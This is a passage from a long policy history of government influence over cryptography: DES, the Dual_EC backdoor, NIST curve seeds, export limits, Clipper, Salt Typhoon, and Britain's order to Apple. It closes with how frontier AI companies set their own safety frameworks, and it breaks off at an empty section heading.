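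The NSA left DES well protected against mathematical shortcuts but weaker against anyone rich enough to try every key. Inman has since described the aim as protecting companies and individuals "[a]gainst anyone other than a country with a dedicated effort". Users of DES could not have known this in 1977, because the reasons for both the harmful and the useful changes were secret.

### Warnings to researchers

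The NSA could influence DES because IBM and the bureau wanted its help, but it had less influence over universities. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes its attempts to gain influence there. In 1975 a researcher with a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant asked whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography, and the foundation's lawyers found no basis for this. In 1977 the foundation agreed to let the NSA review cryptography proposals, but it would not accept objections without reasons.

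From the agency's point of view, the review had already failed once, when it approved a proposal from Ronald Rivest of MIT. Rivest used the money to develop RSA, the public-key system that later protected most encrypted Internet traffic. According to an internal NSA history, the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was planning a conference at Cornell that October, and warned that publishing papers on cryptography might violate arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own. But he had been pressing the same argument inside the agency, which was considering it among other options.

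Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal and promised that the university would defend him. But if a court convicted him, Stanford could not pay the fine or go to jail in his place. Because a long court case would have been harder on his students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, Hellman presented their papers himself while they stood beside him on stage. The government took no action.

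Patent law gave the government a stronger way to restrict encryption research. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep it secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order included no reason, end date or way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests in the press, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

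These orders were routine, though Davida and the Seattle engineers were unusual in objecting publicly. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a critical report by the House Committee on Government Operations, explains that the Patent Office had to issue a secrecy order whenever a defense agency asked for one. The agency's head needed only to believe that disclosure would harm national security. Between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force at any time in the two decades before 1979, and no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. Inventors could claim compensation but had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945.

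Inman's advisers gave him three choices: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. He tried Congress first. His lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a government board restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years. The bill made no progress because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted less Pentagon control over business and research.

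In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Rivest and from Leonard Adleman, another inventor of RSA. He said open publication of the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested the two men talk to the NSA about funding. Adleman protested, fearing the NSA would classify his work. The NSF funded him that December, on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while the government decided. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to outside experts. The NSF agreed to different terms, and Rivest received his funding in September 1981.

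### Voluntary review before publication

Inman had meanwhile begun talking to academics, starting with a hostile audience at Berkeley. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group in 1980 with nine members, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They considered requiring researchers to submit papers to the NSA but rejected the idea. None of them had sought a security clearance for the work, so they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more if the system was voluntary.

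They proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their papers when submitting them to journals. The agency would promptly return each paper and explain, as far as it could, any change, cut or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the advice.

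Hellman voted for the plan. Davida cast the only vote against it, arguing that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The reviewed papers were a sizable share of a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might escape review, either because its author never sent it in or because the journal published it too quickly. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the system, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and the reviewing agency used and understood the science.

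Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the NSA's review of cryptography papers ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect and had not discouraged research over the long term. Both accounts can be true if the NSA never formally ended the review but fewer and fewer papers went through it, which would make this a case of erosion.

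The harm the NSA feared was slow to arrive. Inman found that foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected. That weakens the case for having restrained the research, but it doesn't show that the NSA's fears were unreasonable in 1977, when nobody knew how quickly encryption would spread. Hellman later regretted following his ego in the dispute instead of asking what was right. After foreign hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter, Inman said that if he faced the choice again, he would want to know how quickly strong encryption could reach companies.

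### The AES competition

The NSA still had influence over official standards, which mattered because vendors hesitated to build anything else into their products. In 1987 Congress tried to limit that influence. The Computer Security Act put the National Bureau of Standards, which soon became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in charge of standards for unclassified systems. But the NSA kept an advisory role, and NIST still depended heavily on its expertise.

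When NIST set out to replace DES in 1997, it ran an open competition. Anyone in the world could enter a cipher if it supported keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, came with a full public explanation of its design, and would be free to use. Fifteen entries qualified in 1998. The entrants had a strong reason to break each other's ciphers, and they did so in public. Cryptographers found a flaw in Deutsche Telekom's entry at the same conference where its designers presented it.

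NIST chose five finalists for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 1999. One came from IBM, another from a team that included Bruce Schneier, and a third from a team that included Ross Anderson. The NSA reviewed all five and judged them strong enough for unclassified government data. In October 2000 NIST picked Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it became the standard the following year. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for classified information, up to Top Secret with the longer keys.

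The competition replaced the NSA as the judge of whether a cipher was strong, using a process that users could check. It did nothing to keep strong ciphers away from foreign governments. Export limits were meant to do that, and Washington relaxed them the same year.

Public efforts to find weaknesses in encryption have continued since. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on a shortened version of AES, found with the company's AI model. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack works against seven of the ten rounds that AES uses with a 128-bit key, but even against this shortened version it requires an impractical number of chosen messages.

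### Dual_EC

NIST's next major controversy involved a standard it had not chosen by open competition. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers need good random number generators. In 2006 NIST published four approved designs, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC.

Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points in which "multiplying" one point by a whole number gives another. The multiplication is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the two points. The standard specified two points, P and Q, without explaining where they came from. At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It multiplies Q by *s* and outputs most of the result as random bits, then multiplies P by *s* to get its next secret number.

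Anyone who chose the points so that P equaled *d* times Q, and kept *d*, could predict every later output of the generator. Multiplying a published answer, *s* times Q, by *d* gives *s* times P, which is the generator's next secret number. The generator withholds 16 bits of each answer, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this problem at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone, since they could not show that anyone had kept *d*.

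In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, Schneier wrote at the time that Dual_EC "makes no sense as a trap door" because it was public and rather obvious. He also thought it was too slow for anyone to want. But companies did use it, and RSA Security, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman founded, had made it the default in a widely used programming toolkit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that included this choice. The company denied knowingly weakening its products.

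In September 2013, The New York Times and others published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described the agency's efforts to influence encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC, and in April 2014 it removed the algorithm from the draft standard. An outside panel that included Rivest and Lipner told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research director, said it was regrettable that the agency had kept supporting Dual_EC after researchers warned in 2007 of a possible backdoor, but he did not admit that there was one.

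Later that year it became clear that intruders could also benefit from such a design. Juniper Networks, whose equipment protected many company and government networks, disclosed that someone had inserted unauthorized code into its products. Juniper had used Dual_EC with its own value of Q, and in 2012 the intruder had replaced that value with another. Anyone who knew the secret number matching the new value could decrypt the traffic.

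### The elliptic curve seeds

Dual_EC increased suspicion of other unexplained numbers that the NSA had supplied. The most widely used elliptic curves, including one called P-256 that protects much of the web, come from a NIST standard of 2000. The process for creating them feeds a number called a seed through a hash function, which scrambles it irreversibly, and uses the output to set the shape of the curve. A designer therefore can't choose a curve directly, but one who secretly knew how to break a rare kind of curve could try different seeds until one produced a curve of that kind.

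The NSA supplied the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). The best available account was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician who died in 2023, had made them by hashing a joke, something like a request that he and a colleague get a raise, and then forgot the exact words. Enthusiasts tried to guess the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for it. In *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Schneier (2023) noted that these seeds were unrelated to the constants in Dual_EC, which he said the NSA had backdoored.

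In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude found the answer in less than half an hour, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time on the computer's clock. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the generator's 1,842nd seed became the published one.

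In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with his own program and calculated how much room the NSA would have had to cheat. The most serious suggestion of how it might have cheated, by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, required searching about 2⁷⁰ seeds. If the NSA could have pretended that the clock showed any second in 1997 or 1998, and then picked any of the first 16 usable seeds, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options, roughly a trillion times too few.

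The generator also produced about as many usable seeds that NIST did not publish as ones it did, including one for P-256 that came before the chosen seed. Nobody knows why the NSA skipped them. Valsorda suspects a bug or a quirk in the checking program, and his allowance of 16 seeds is large enough to cover the skipped ones.

The finding does not rule out every possible backdoor. If the NSA knew of a weakness that affects one curve in a million, a billion options would have been enough to find a weak curve. But cryptographers would have to have missed a weakness that common for more than 25 years. Most specialists already trusted the curves, and Valsorda now recommends them over Curve25519, a popular alternative that Bernstein designed partly to avoid unexplained constants. If the NSA still had the few lines of code it had used, it could have ended the suspicion in 2000 by publishing them.

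### Post-quantum standards

Valsorda notes that the curves have been cleared of suspicion shortly before they are due to be replaced. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, so NIST has been choosing replacements. It announced another open competition in 2016 and this time asked entrants to explain where their constants came from. Of the 82 entries it received, 69 met the requirements.

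Several entries in NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition survived for years before someone broke them. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed he could break Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That July NIST selected another scheme, SIKE, for further study. Within weeks two researchers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on a single processor core, though the idea behind it was 11 years old. Neither scheme was among the first three post-quantum standards NIST published in August 2024.

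Some suspicion of the NSA remained despite the open process. In 2022 the agency's head of cybersecurity said the new standards had no backdoors. A few months later Bernstein, who had worked on several of the entries, sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA.

NIST is still running a separate contest for additional signature schemes and advanced nine candidates to a third round in May 2026. Two months later, Anthropic announced that its researchers, using Claude Mythos Preview, had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, one of the nine. The model did most of the research, while people set the direction and checked the results. Because HAWK was still only a candidate, no product had to change.

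## Export limits and key escrow for encryption

Anyone in the world can use the ciphers that NIST picks in its open contests, but until January 2000 American companies faced strict limits on the strength of the encryption they could sell abroad. In the 1990s the US government also tried key escrow, in which somebody keeps a copy of each encryption key so that the government can obtain it.

### Licensing by key length

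Each foreign sale needed a license, which could take weeks or months to get, longer than many businesses allowed for buying a whole computer system. The license also required the final customer's name, which software companies often couldn't give because they sold through resellers. Diffie and Landau add that the law didn't take into account whether a refusal would work, so officials could block a sale even if the customer could buy an equally good product from another country.

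Officials tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength, as measured by key length. Licensing officers could at least check key length easily, but it was a poor dividing line because a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products with keys of up to 40 bits would get quick export approval if they used one of two algorithms, both RSA trade secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department also allowed exports of some DES software to banks and to foreign subsidiaries under American control.

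Suppose an attacker can find a key only by trying possible values, using a machine that tests a trillion a second, about 11 times as fast as the machine that broke DES in 1998. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so trying them all takes about a second. A 56-bit key has about 72,000 trillion, which takes about 20 hours. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which takes about ten billion billion years. On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through the search.

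| Key length | Where it came up in the policy | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Limit for quick export approval from 1992 | 1 second |
| 56 bits | DES, which companies could export to most countries from 1998 | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | Limit for mass-market products in a 1998 international agreement | 7 months |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip of 1993 | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | Standard for electronic commerce by 1999 | Ten billion billion years |

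In 1992 a personal computer needed about a month to find a 40-bit key. That would stop a casual snoop, but not a competitor who wanted a company's product plans. Diffie and Landau point out that the NSA had reason to dislike even 40-bit encryption if enough people used it. Interception equipment must select messages for recording within a fraction of a second. When few messages are encrypted, encryption marks a message as interesting. If a few percent of the world's traffic were encrypted, even weakly, the equipment could no longer pick out the important messages, and recording everything would fill its disks.

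### Weaker products at home

*Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history of the dispute by Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), reports that Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate, weaker versions of their products for foreign markets. The paper, which comes from a think tank that favors strong encryption, adds that many smaller companies couldn't afford to make two versions, so they sold the export version to American customers too.

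Making a separate version for export caused problems beyond the extra programming. The domestic and foreign products usually had to work together, and foreign customers could see that Americans were getting a stronger version. Companies also had an incentive to build in whichever algorithm they expected the government to approve, even for products they might never export.

Diffie and Landau concede that companies would have paid to make separate domestic and export versions if Americans had wanted security badly enough. So the export rules were only partly to blame for weak security in products sold in the United States. The rules made strong encryption more expensive, but Ross Anderson showed that buyers already gave sellers little reason to provide it.

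### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed Clipper, a microchip that would encrypt telephone calls. Its encryption was much stronger than DES, but the government would be able to decrypt calls when the law allowed it.

Each chip had its own permanent key, split into two halves. NIST kept one half and the Treasury Department kept the other, so neither agency could listen in alone. When two people made a secure call, their phones set up a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation. The chip also transmitted a short block of data, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the temporary key encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could record the call, identify the chip, get both halves of its permanent key, and use them to recover the temporary key.

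The NSA designed the cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret, so companies could use it only in hardware they made in cooperation with the government. To reassure the public, the government let a panel of outside experts examine it. The panel expected that it would take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what trying every DES key cost in 1993. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than DES's, so the estimate implies that the cost of computing halves every 18 months.

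NIST asked for public comments and received 320, of which two were favorable. Many people did not trust the government to hold the keys. Diffie objected that escrow would bring back the reliance on a third party that public-key cryptography had removed. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) adds that a store of keys would let hackers open everything by breaching one target, an objection researchers still make. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to.

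Companies had commercial objections to the chips, which were expensive, came from a single supplier and might not work with other products. Foley writes that industry leaders supported Clipper, but 26 large computer companies criticized the plan through their trade association within weeks. AT&T agreed to put the chip in its new secure phone but also signed an industry letter to President Clinton expressing concern.

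In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the access field. The receiving chip used only a short check to verify the field, so a user could generate fake fields until one passed. The callers would still have Skipjack's full strength, but the police would get no useful information from the field. The flaw undermined the government's reason for building the chip, though it did not expose calls to eavesdroppers.

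The lack of buyers probably hurt the Clipper chip more than Blaze's discovery did, though Kehl and colleagues call the discovery the final death blow. A poll in March 1994, before Blaze published, had already found that 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip. The government made escrow a federal standard in February 1994 and promised to buy large numbers of Clipper devices, hoping that private customers would follow, but few people bought them. The Pentagon had tried a similar approach with the Orange Book, and in both cases government orders were too small to create a private market for something that private buyers didn't want.

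The administration then tried escrow in software, with private companies holding the keys under government certification. From the start of 1997, companies could export DES products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for escrow, which by then had a bad reputation. That year, specialists including Blaze, Diffie and Rivest concluded that such systems would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than ordinary encryption. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which represents mainly rich countries, declined to endorse the idea, and the European Commission rejected it. In September 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition and allowed exports of 56-bit products to most countries after a single review.

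### How the strict limits ended

By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries that made or distributed encryption products. They judged the products comparable on average to American ones. In a 1998 study that argued for ending the controls, the Economic Strategy Institute projected that they would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The range is so wide that it gives little idea of the size of the loss. But the Commerce Department and the NSA had themselves predicted in 1996 that sales of some products could rise "by orders of magnitude" if companies could export stronger encryption.

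Software was also much harder to stop at a border than equipment. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad through the Internet, and the Justice Department investigated him for about three years without bringing charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government didn't challenge the publication.

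The government had difficulty applying export limits to books because the Constitution protects them. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Officials said he could export the book without a license but would need one for a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

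As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program online, and he argued that the license requirement amounted to censorship in advance. He won in the district court and again in the court of appeals in May 1999. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules first and persuaded the court to declare the matter moot. According to the Congressional Research Service, such cases generally depended on whether the judge saw source code as expression or as a working device. The Supreme Court never decided the question, so the free-speech cases put pressure on the government but did not defeat it.

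In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Commerce normally had to consider whether foreign companies sold a comparable product, but Clinton exempted encryption from that rule because, he said, the facts were classified. His order also gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy, and the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce. The transfer therefore changed little at first, although it made later changes easier to fit into ordinary trade rules.

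For a while Washington also seemed to be winning support abroad for limits on encryption. In December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Then reports about ECHELON, an eavesdropping network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, convinced many Europeans that American agencies were spying on their businesses. European governments became less willing to restrict their citizens' access to strong encryption.

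The final pressure to loosen the controls came from Congress. A bill to end most of them had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority, although the armed services and intelligence committees had rewritten it to be much more restrictive. In September 1999, as the bill headed to the full House, the White House announced that it would make similar changes by regulation. Diffie and Landau see this as a capitulation that let the administration keep its discretion, since a regulation is easier to tighten again than a law.

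### What remained after January 2000

The rule of January 14, 2000 allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to private customers in most countries. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), a company still had to submit its product for a technical review, could usually ship it 30 days later, and then had to report many of its sales. "Retail" products, meaning those that were generally available, easy to install and hard to modify, could also go to foreign governments. Other products needed a license for many government customers, and sales to embargoed countries remained banned.

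High-end network equipment did not count as retail, so its export remained restricted. Diffie and Landau explain that the NSA kept this restriction because national communications systems were the main target of American interception. In October 2000 the government eased this restriction too, for the European Union and eight other countries.

In fiscal 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration approved 842 license applications worth about $1.9 billion, denied nine worth about $3 million, and returned another 243 without a decision. The remaining controls may still have had an effect despite the few denials, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply. The Commerce Department has since simplified the rules, for instance by letting companies classify many products themselves, but encryption is still a controlled export.

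### The government's case

Even Diffie and Landau, who criticized the export limits, write that the limits kept cryptography from spreading widely for forty of the fifty years the United States used them. The Bureau of Export Administration still thought in 2001 that they could be "very effective" because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption and most of the countries with the skills to compete shared American security concerns.

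Officials said strong encryption would deprive them of foreign intelligence and hide the plans of terrorists and drug smugglers from the police. They described these losses in general terms, and the Bureau's report contains no count of failed wiretaps or unreadable messages. Some of the secrecy was unavoidable, because publishing a list of messages the NSA could no longer read would also reveal which ones it could. But the secrecy left the public unable to weigh the losses against the harm to business and privacy.

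The National Research Council's 1996 study was the best independent check on the policy. Thirteen of the 16 panel members were cleared to see secret evidence, and many had worked in government. The panel concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that the public could debate the policy reasonably without classified information. It recommended loosening export controls, including allowing easy export of DES, but not ending them entirely.

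The administration also weakened its own coalition. Diffie and Landau argue that most American interception targeted foreign countries, many of them friendly, which made it awkward to defend in public. Officials talked about criminals instead, and their proposals moved toward court orders against individual suspects. That suited the police, but the intelligence agencies wanted to search large volumes of traffic and lost interest in proposals that didn't help them do it.

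### Export-grade keys in 2015

When the Pentagon switched off Selective Availability, civilian GPS improved within hours. The export limits on encryption continued to have effects long after the government relaxed them, because companies had written them into their software.

A browser and a website begin a secure connection by agreeing on which encryption to use. In the 1990s designers included a weak "export-grade" option so that an American website could connect to a browser sold abroad. After 2000 nobody needed it, but it stayed in many programs, largely unnoticed.

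In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on this leftover option. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a public wireless connection, alters the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit RSA key, which some browsers, including ones on Android and Apple devices, accepted because of a flaw. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. By 2015 factoring a 512-bit number took only hours, after which the attacker could read passwords and anything else sent over the connection.

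Logjam followed in May and used the same trick against the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, and most of the computation needed to break a connection depends only on that number. The researchers did that computation once, in about a week, and could then break individual connections in about a minute.

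The researchers scanned the Internet for servers that still accepted the weak keys. When they announced FREAK, about 26 percent of all servers offering encrypted web connections did. For Logjam, the figure was 8.4 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. These counts measure exposure, not theft, since an attacker also needed a position on the network and, for FREAK, a victim with a flawed browser.

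Kehl and colleagues blame both attacks directly on the decision to split encryption into domestic and export grades. The weak export-grade option would not have existed without the export rules, but software makers had 15 years after January 2000 to remove it. Few had reason to look for it, since it caused no trouble until somebody attacked it. The users it exposed in 2015 included Americans, and the intelligence advantage that had justified it had disappeared long before.

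### Wiretap mandates and Salt Typhoon

Congress had more success with telephones than the White House had with Clipper. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires phone companies to build their networks so that they can intercept a customer's calls and deliver them to the government, along with records of whom the customer called, while protecting everyone else's privacy. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission extended CALEA to broadband providers and many Internet phone services.

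The law preserves police access to ordinary calls, but it doesn't require a carrier to decrypt a message that a customer encrypted unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the key. Privacy groups won this exemption while Clipper was failing.

The wiretap mandate also created a security risk. In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into American phone companies. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) lists at least eight companies, while Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) lists at least nine and reports that the hackers also reached the systems that handle wiretap requests. In a joint statement, the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen call records, read the messages of a few people in government or politics,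 and copied information covered by court-ordered requests from American law enforcement.

Salt Typhoon supports the old warning that a system built to give police access will also attract spies, but it doesn't show that the wiretap systems let the hackers in. According to the FCC, the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and they could have stolen call records from networks that had no wiretap equipment.

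In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their whole networks against unlawful interception, which would be difficult without basic steps such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. In November 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling, holding that the law covers lawful wiretaps in one part of a network and doesn't dictate how carriers run the rest. It also pointed to carriers' promises to patch equipment faster and share more information. Commissioner Anna M. Gomez objected that the hack had shown how little incentive companies have to fix such weaknesses (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025).

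A bipartisan Senate bill would create best practices with independent certification, but carriers could choose whether to take part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). The government had also been slow to act on earlier evidence. About four years ago, it received a warning that weaknesses in the phone networks had become "perilous" (Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*).

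### Britain's order to Apple

In September 2014 Apple and then Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default. James Comey, the FBI director, said this would let people "place themselves beyond the law" and asked Congress to act. Officials called the problem "going dark". Most of them wanted companies to find a way to answer court orders, and no longer asked for an escrow system designed by the government. Most cryptographers consider this a backdoor too.

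Britain has gone further than the United States. Under its Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the government can issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to keep or build the ability to help investigators. Apple stores the keys to most iCloud backups and photos, so it can hand over their contents in response to a lawful request. But its optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot decrypt the data.

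In February 2025, after receiving a notice, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. Reports of the notice angered American officials, and President Trump compared it to something you hear about in China. Britain reportedly dropped that notice and issued another covering only British users (Constantin (2026), *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). According to the civil liberties group Liberty (2026), by August 2026 Apple had filed a second complaint with the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases.

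The government had refused to confirm that any notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that one did, ruling that officials had not shown that confirmation would harm national security. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes the government's reply that a judge can already authorize a search of a criminal's home or car and "the online world is no different". The government also says the notice only requires Apple to maintain help it has given the police for years.

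That is a fair description of ordinary iCloud accounts, but to do the same for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, Apple would have to get the keys back, which the feature is designed to prevent. Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. Governments could at least set key length somewhere between weak and strong, but there is no similar middle ground in whether a company can decrypt an account.

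Under the export rules of the 1990s, Americans could in principle buy stronger encryption than foreigners. The British government's order has had the opposite effect, leaving British users with weaker protection than Apple's customers in other countries where the feature is available. Whether this catches more criminals depends partly on whether criminals move to other services. Leahy expected in 1994 that they would, but Martin notes that technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, argued in 2018 that they would not simply switch.

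The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, including Apple's argument that the Act gives the government no power to regulate the security a company offers its customers. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), new users in Britain still couldn't turn on Advanced Data Protection in late November 2026. Those who already had it will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not yet set a deadline.

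## Who sets the safeguards on frontier AI

Apple can resist the British government's order because it wrote the software and decides who holds the keys. Frontier AI companies are in a similar position. They design the models, run them on computers they own or rent, and have written most of the safety rules that apply to them.

The US government paid for much of the early AI research. From the 1960s, DARPA was the main backer of the first large AI laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Frontier models were later developed with private money. Google introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and investors and technology companies paid for the computing that followed.

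### Public and private money

The most detailed count of recent federal spending is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Between 2013 and 2024 the government put about $20.4 billion into AI, including $15.9 billion in research grants and $3.9 billion in contracts. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 14 times as much as the government spent in those 12 years.

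Grants made up 86 percent of the $5.9 billion that the government spent on AI in 2024. Nearly four-fifths of the grant money came from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services, which mainly support universities and medical research. The Defense Department accounted for about $600 million, or 74 percent, of the $810 million in contracts and similar agreements.

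These figures come from a public procurement database that omits classified contracts, so the government's true total is higher. But even ten times the recorded purchases would have equaled less than 3 percent of the next year's private investment. The private figure is also too low, because it excludes what companies such as Google and Meta spend on AI from their own profits.

The government's share of the leading companies' revenue is harder to estimate, but contracts give a rough upper limit. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so the full $200 million, if paid in one year, would have been about 1.5 percent of it.

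The state plays a larger role in China. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

### How a company's safety framework works

Researchers worried about dangerous AI before governments did. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a survey of 51 experts. In it, 98 percent agreed that leading laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93 percent thought a laboratory should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous ones. The sample was small and came from people already working on the problem, but the companies took up the idea. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

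A framework links a capability threshold to an evaluation and a required safeguard. One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological or chemical weapon. In its 2025 evaluation of Claude Opus 4, the company asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the Internet.

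Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. It added classifiers, which are smaller models that screen questions and answers for weapons content. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

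Each frontier AI company decides where the threshold lies, how thoroughly to test, what a borderline result means and whether the safeguard is good enough. It can also rewrite its safety framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It would now consider a delay if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

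Both companies reason that stopping alone would give the lead to someone less careful. They may well be right, but this reasoning makes the strictness of each company's safeguards depend partly on its least careful rival.

Customers push AI companies toward reliability and privacy, since a model that invents facts or leaks documents hurts the business using it. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack, whose victims would mostly be other people. Anderson described the same problem with insecure software.

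The law has begun to enforce the safety commitments that companies write for themselves. A California statute of September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own protocols, but the company still chooses the thresholds in them.

### The break-ins of 2026

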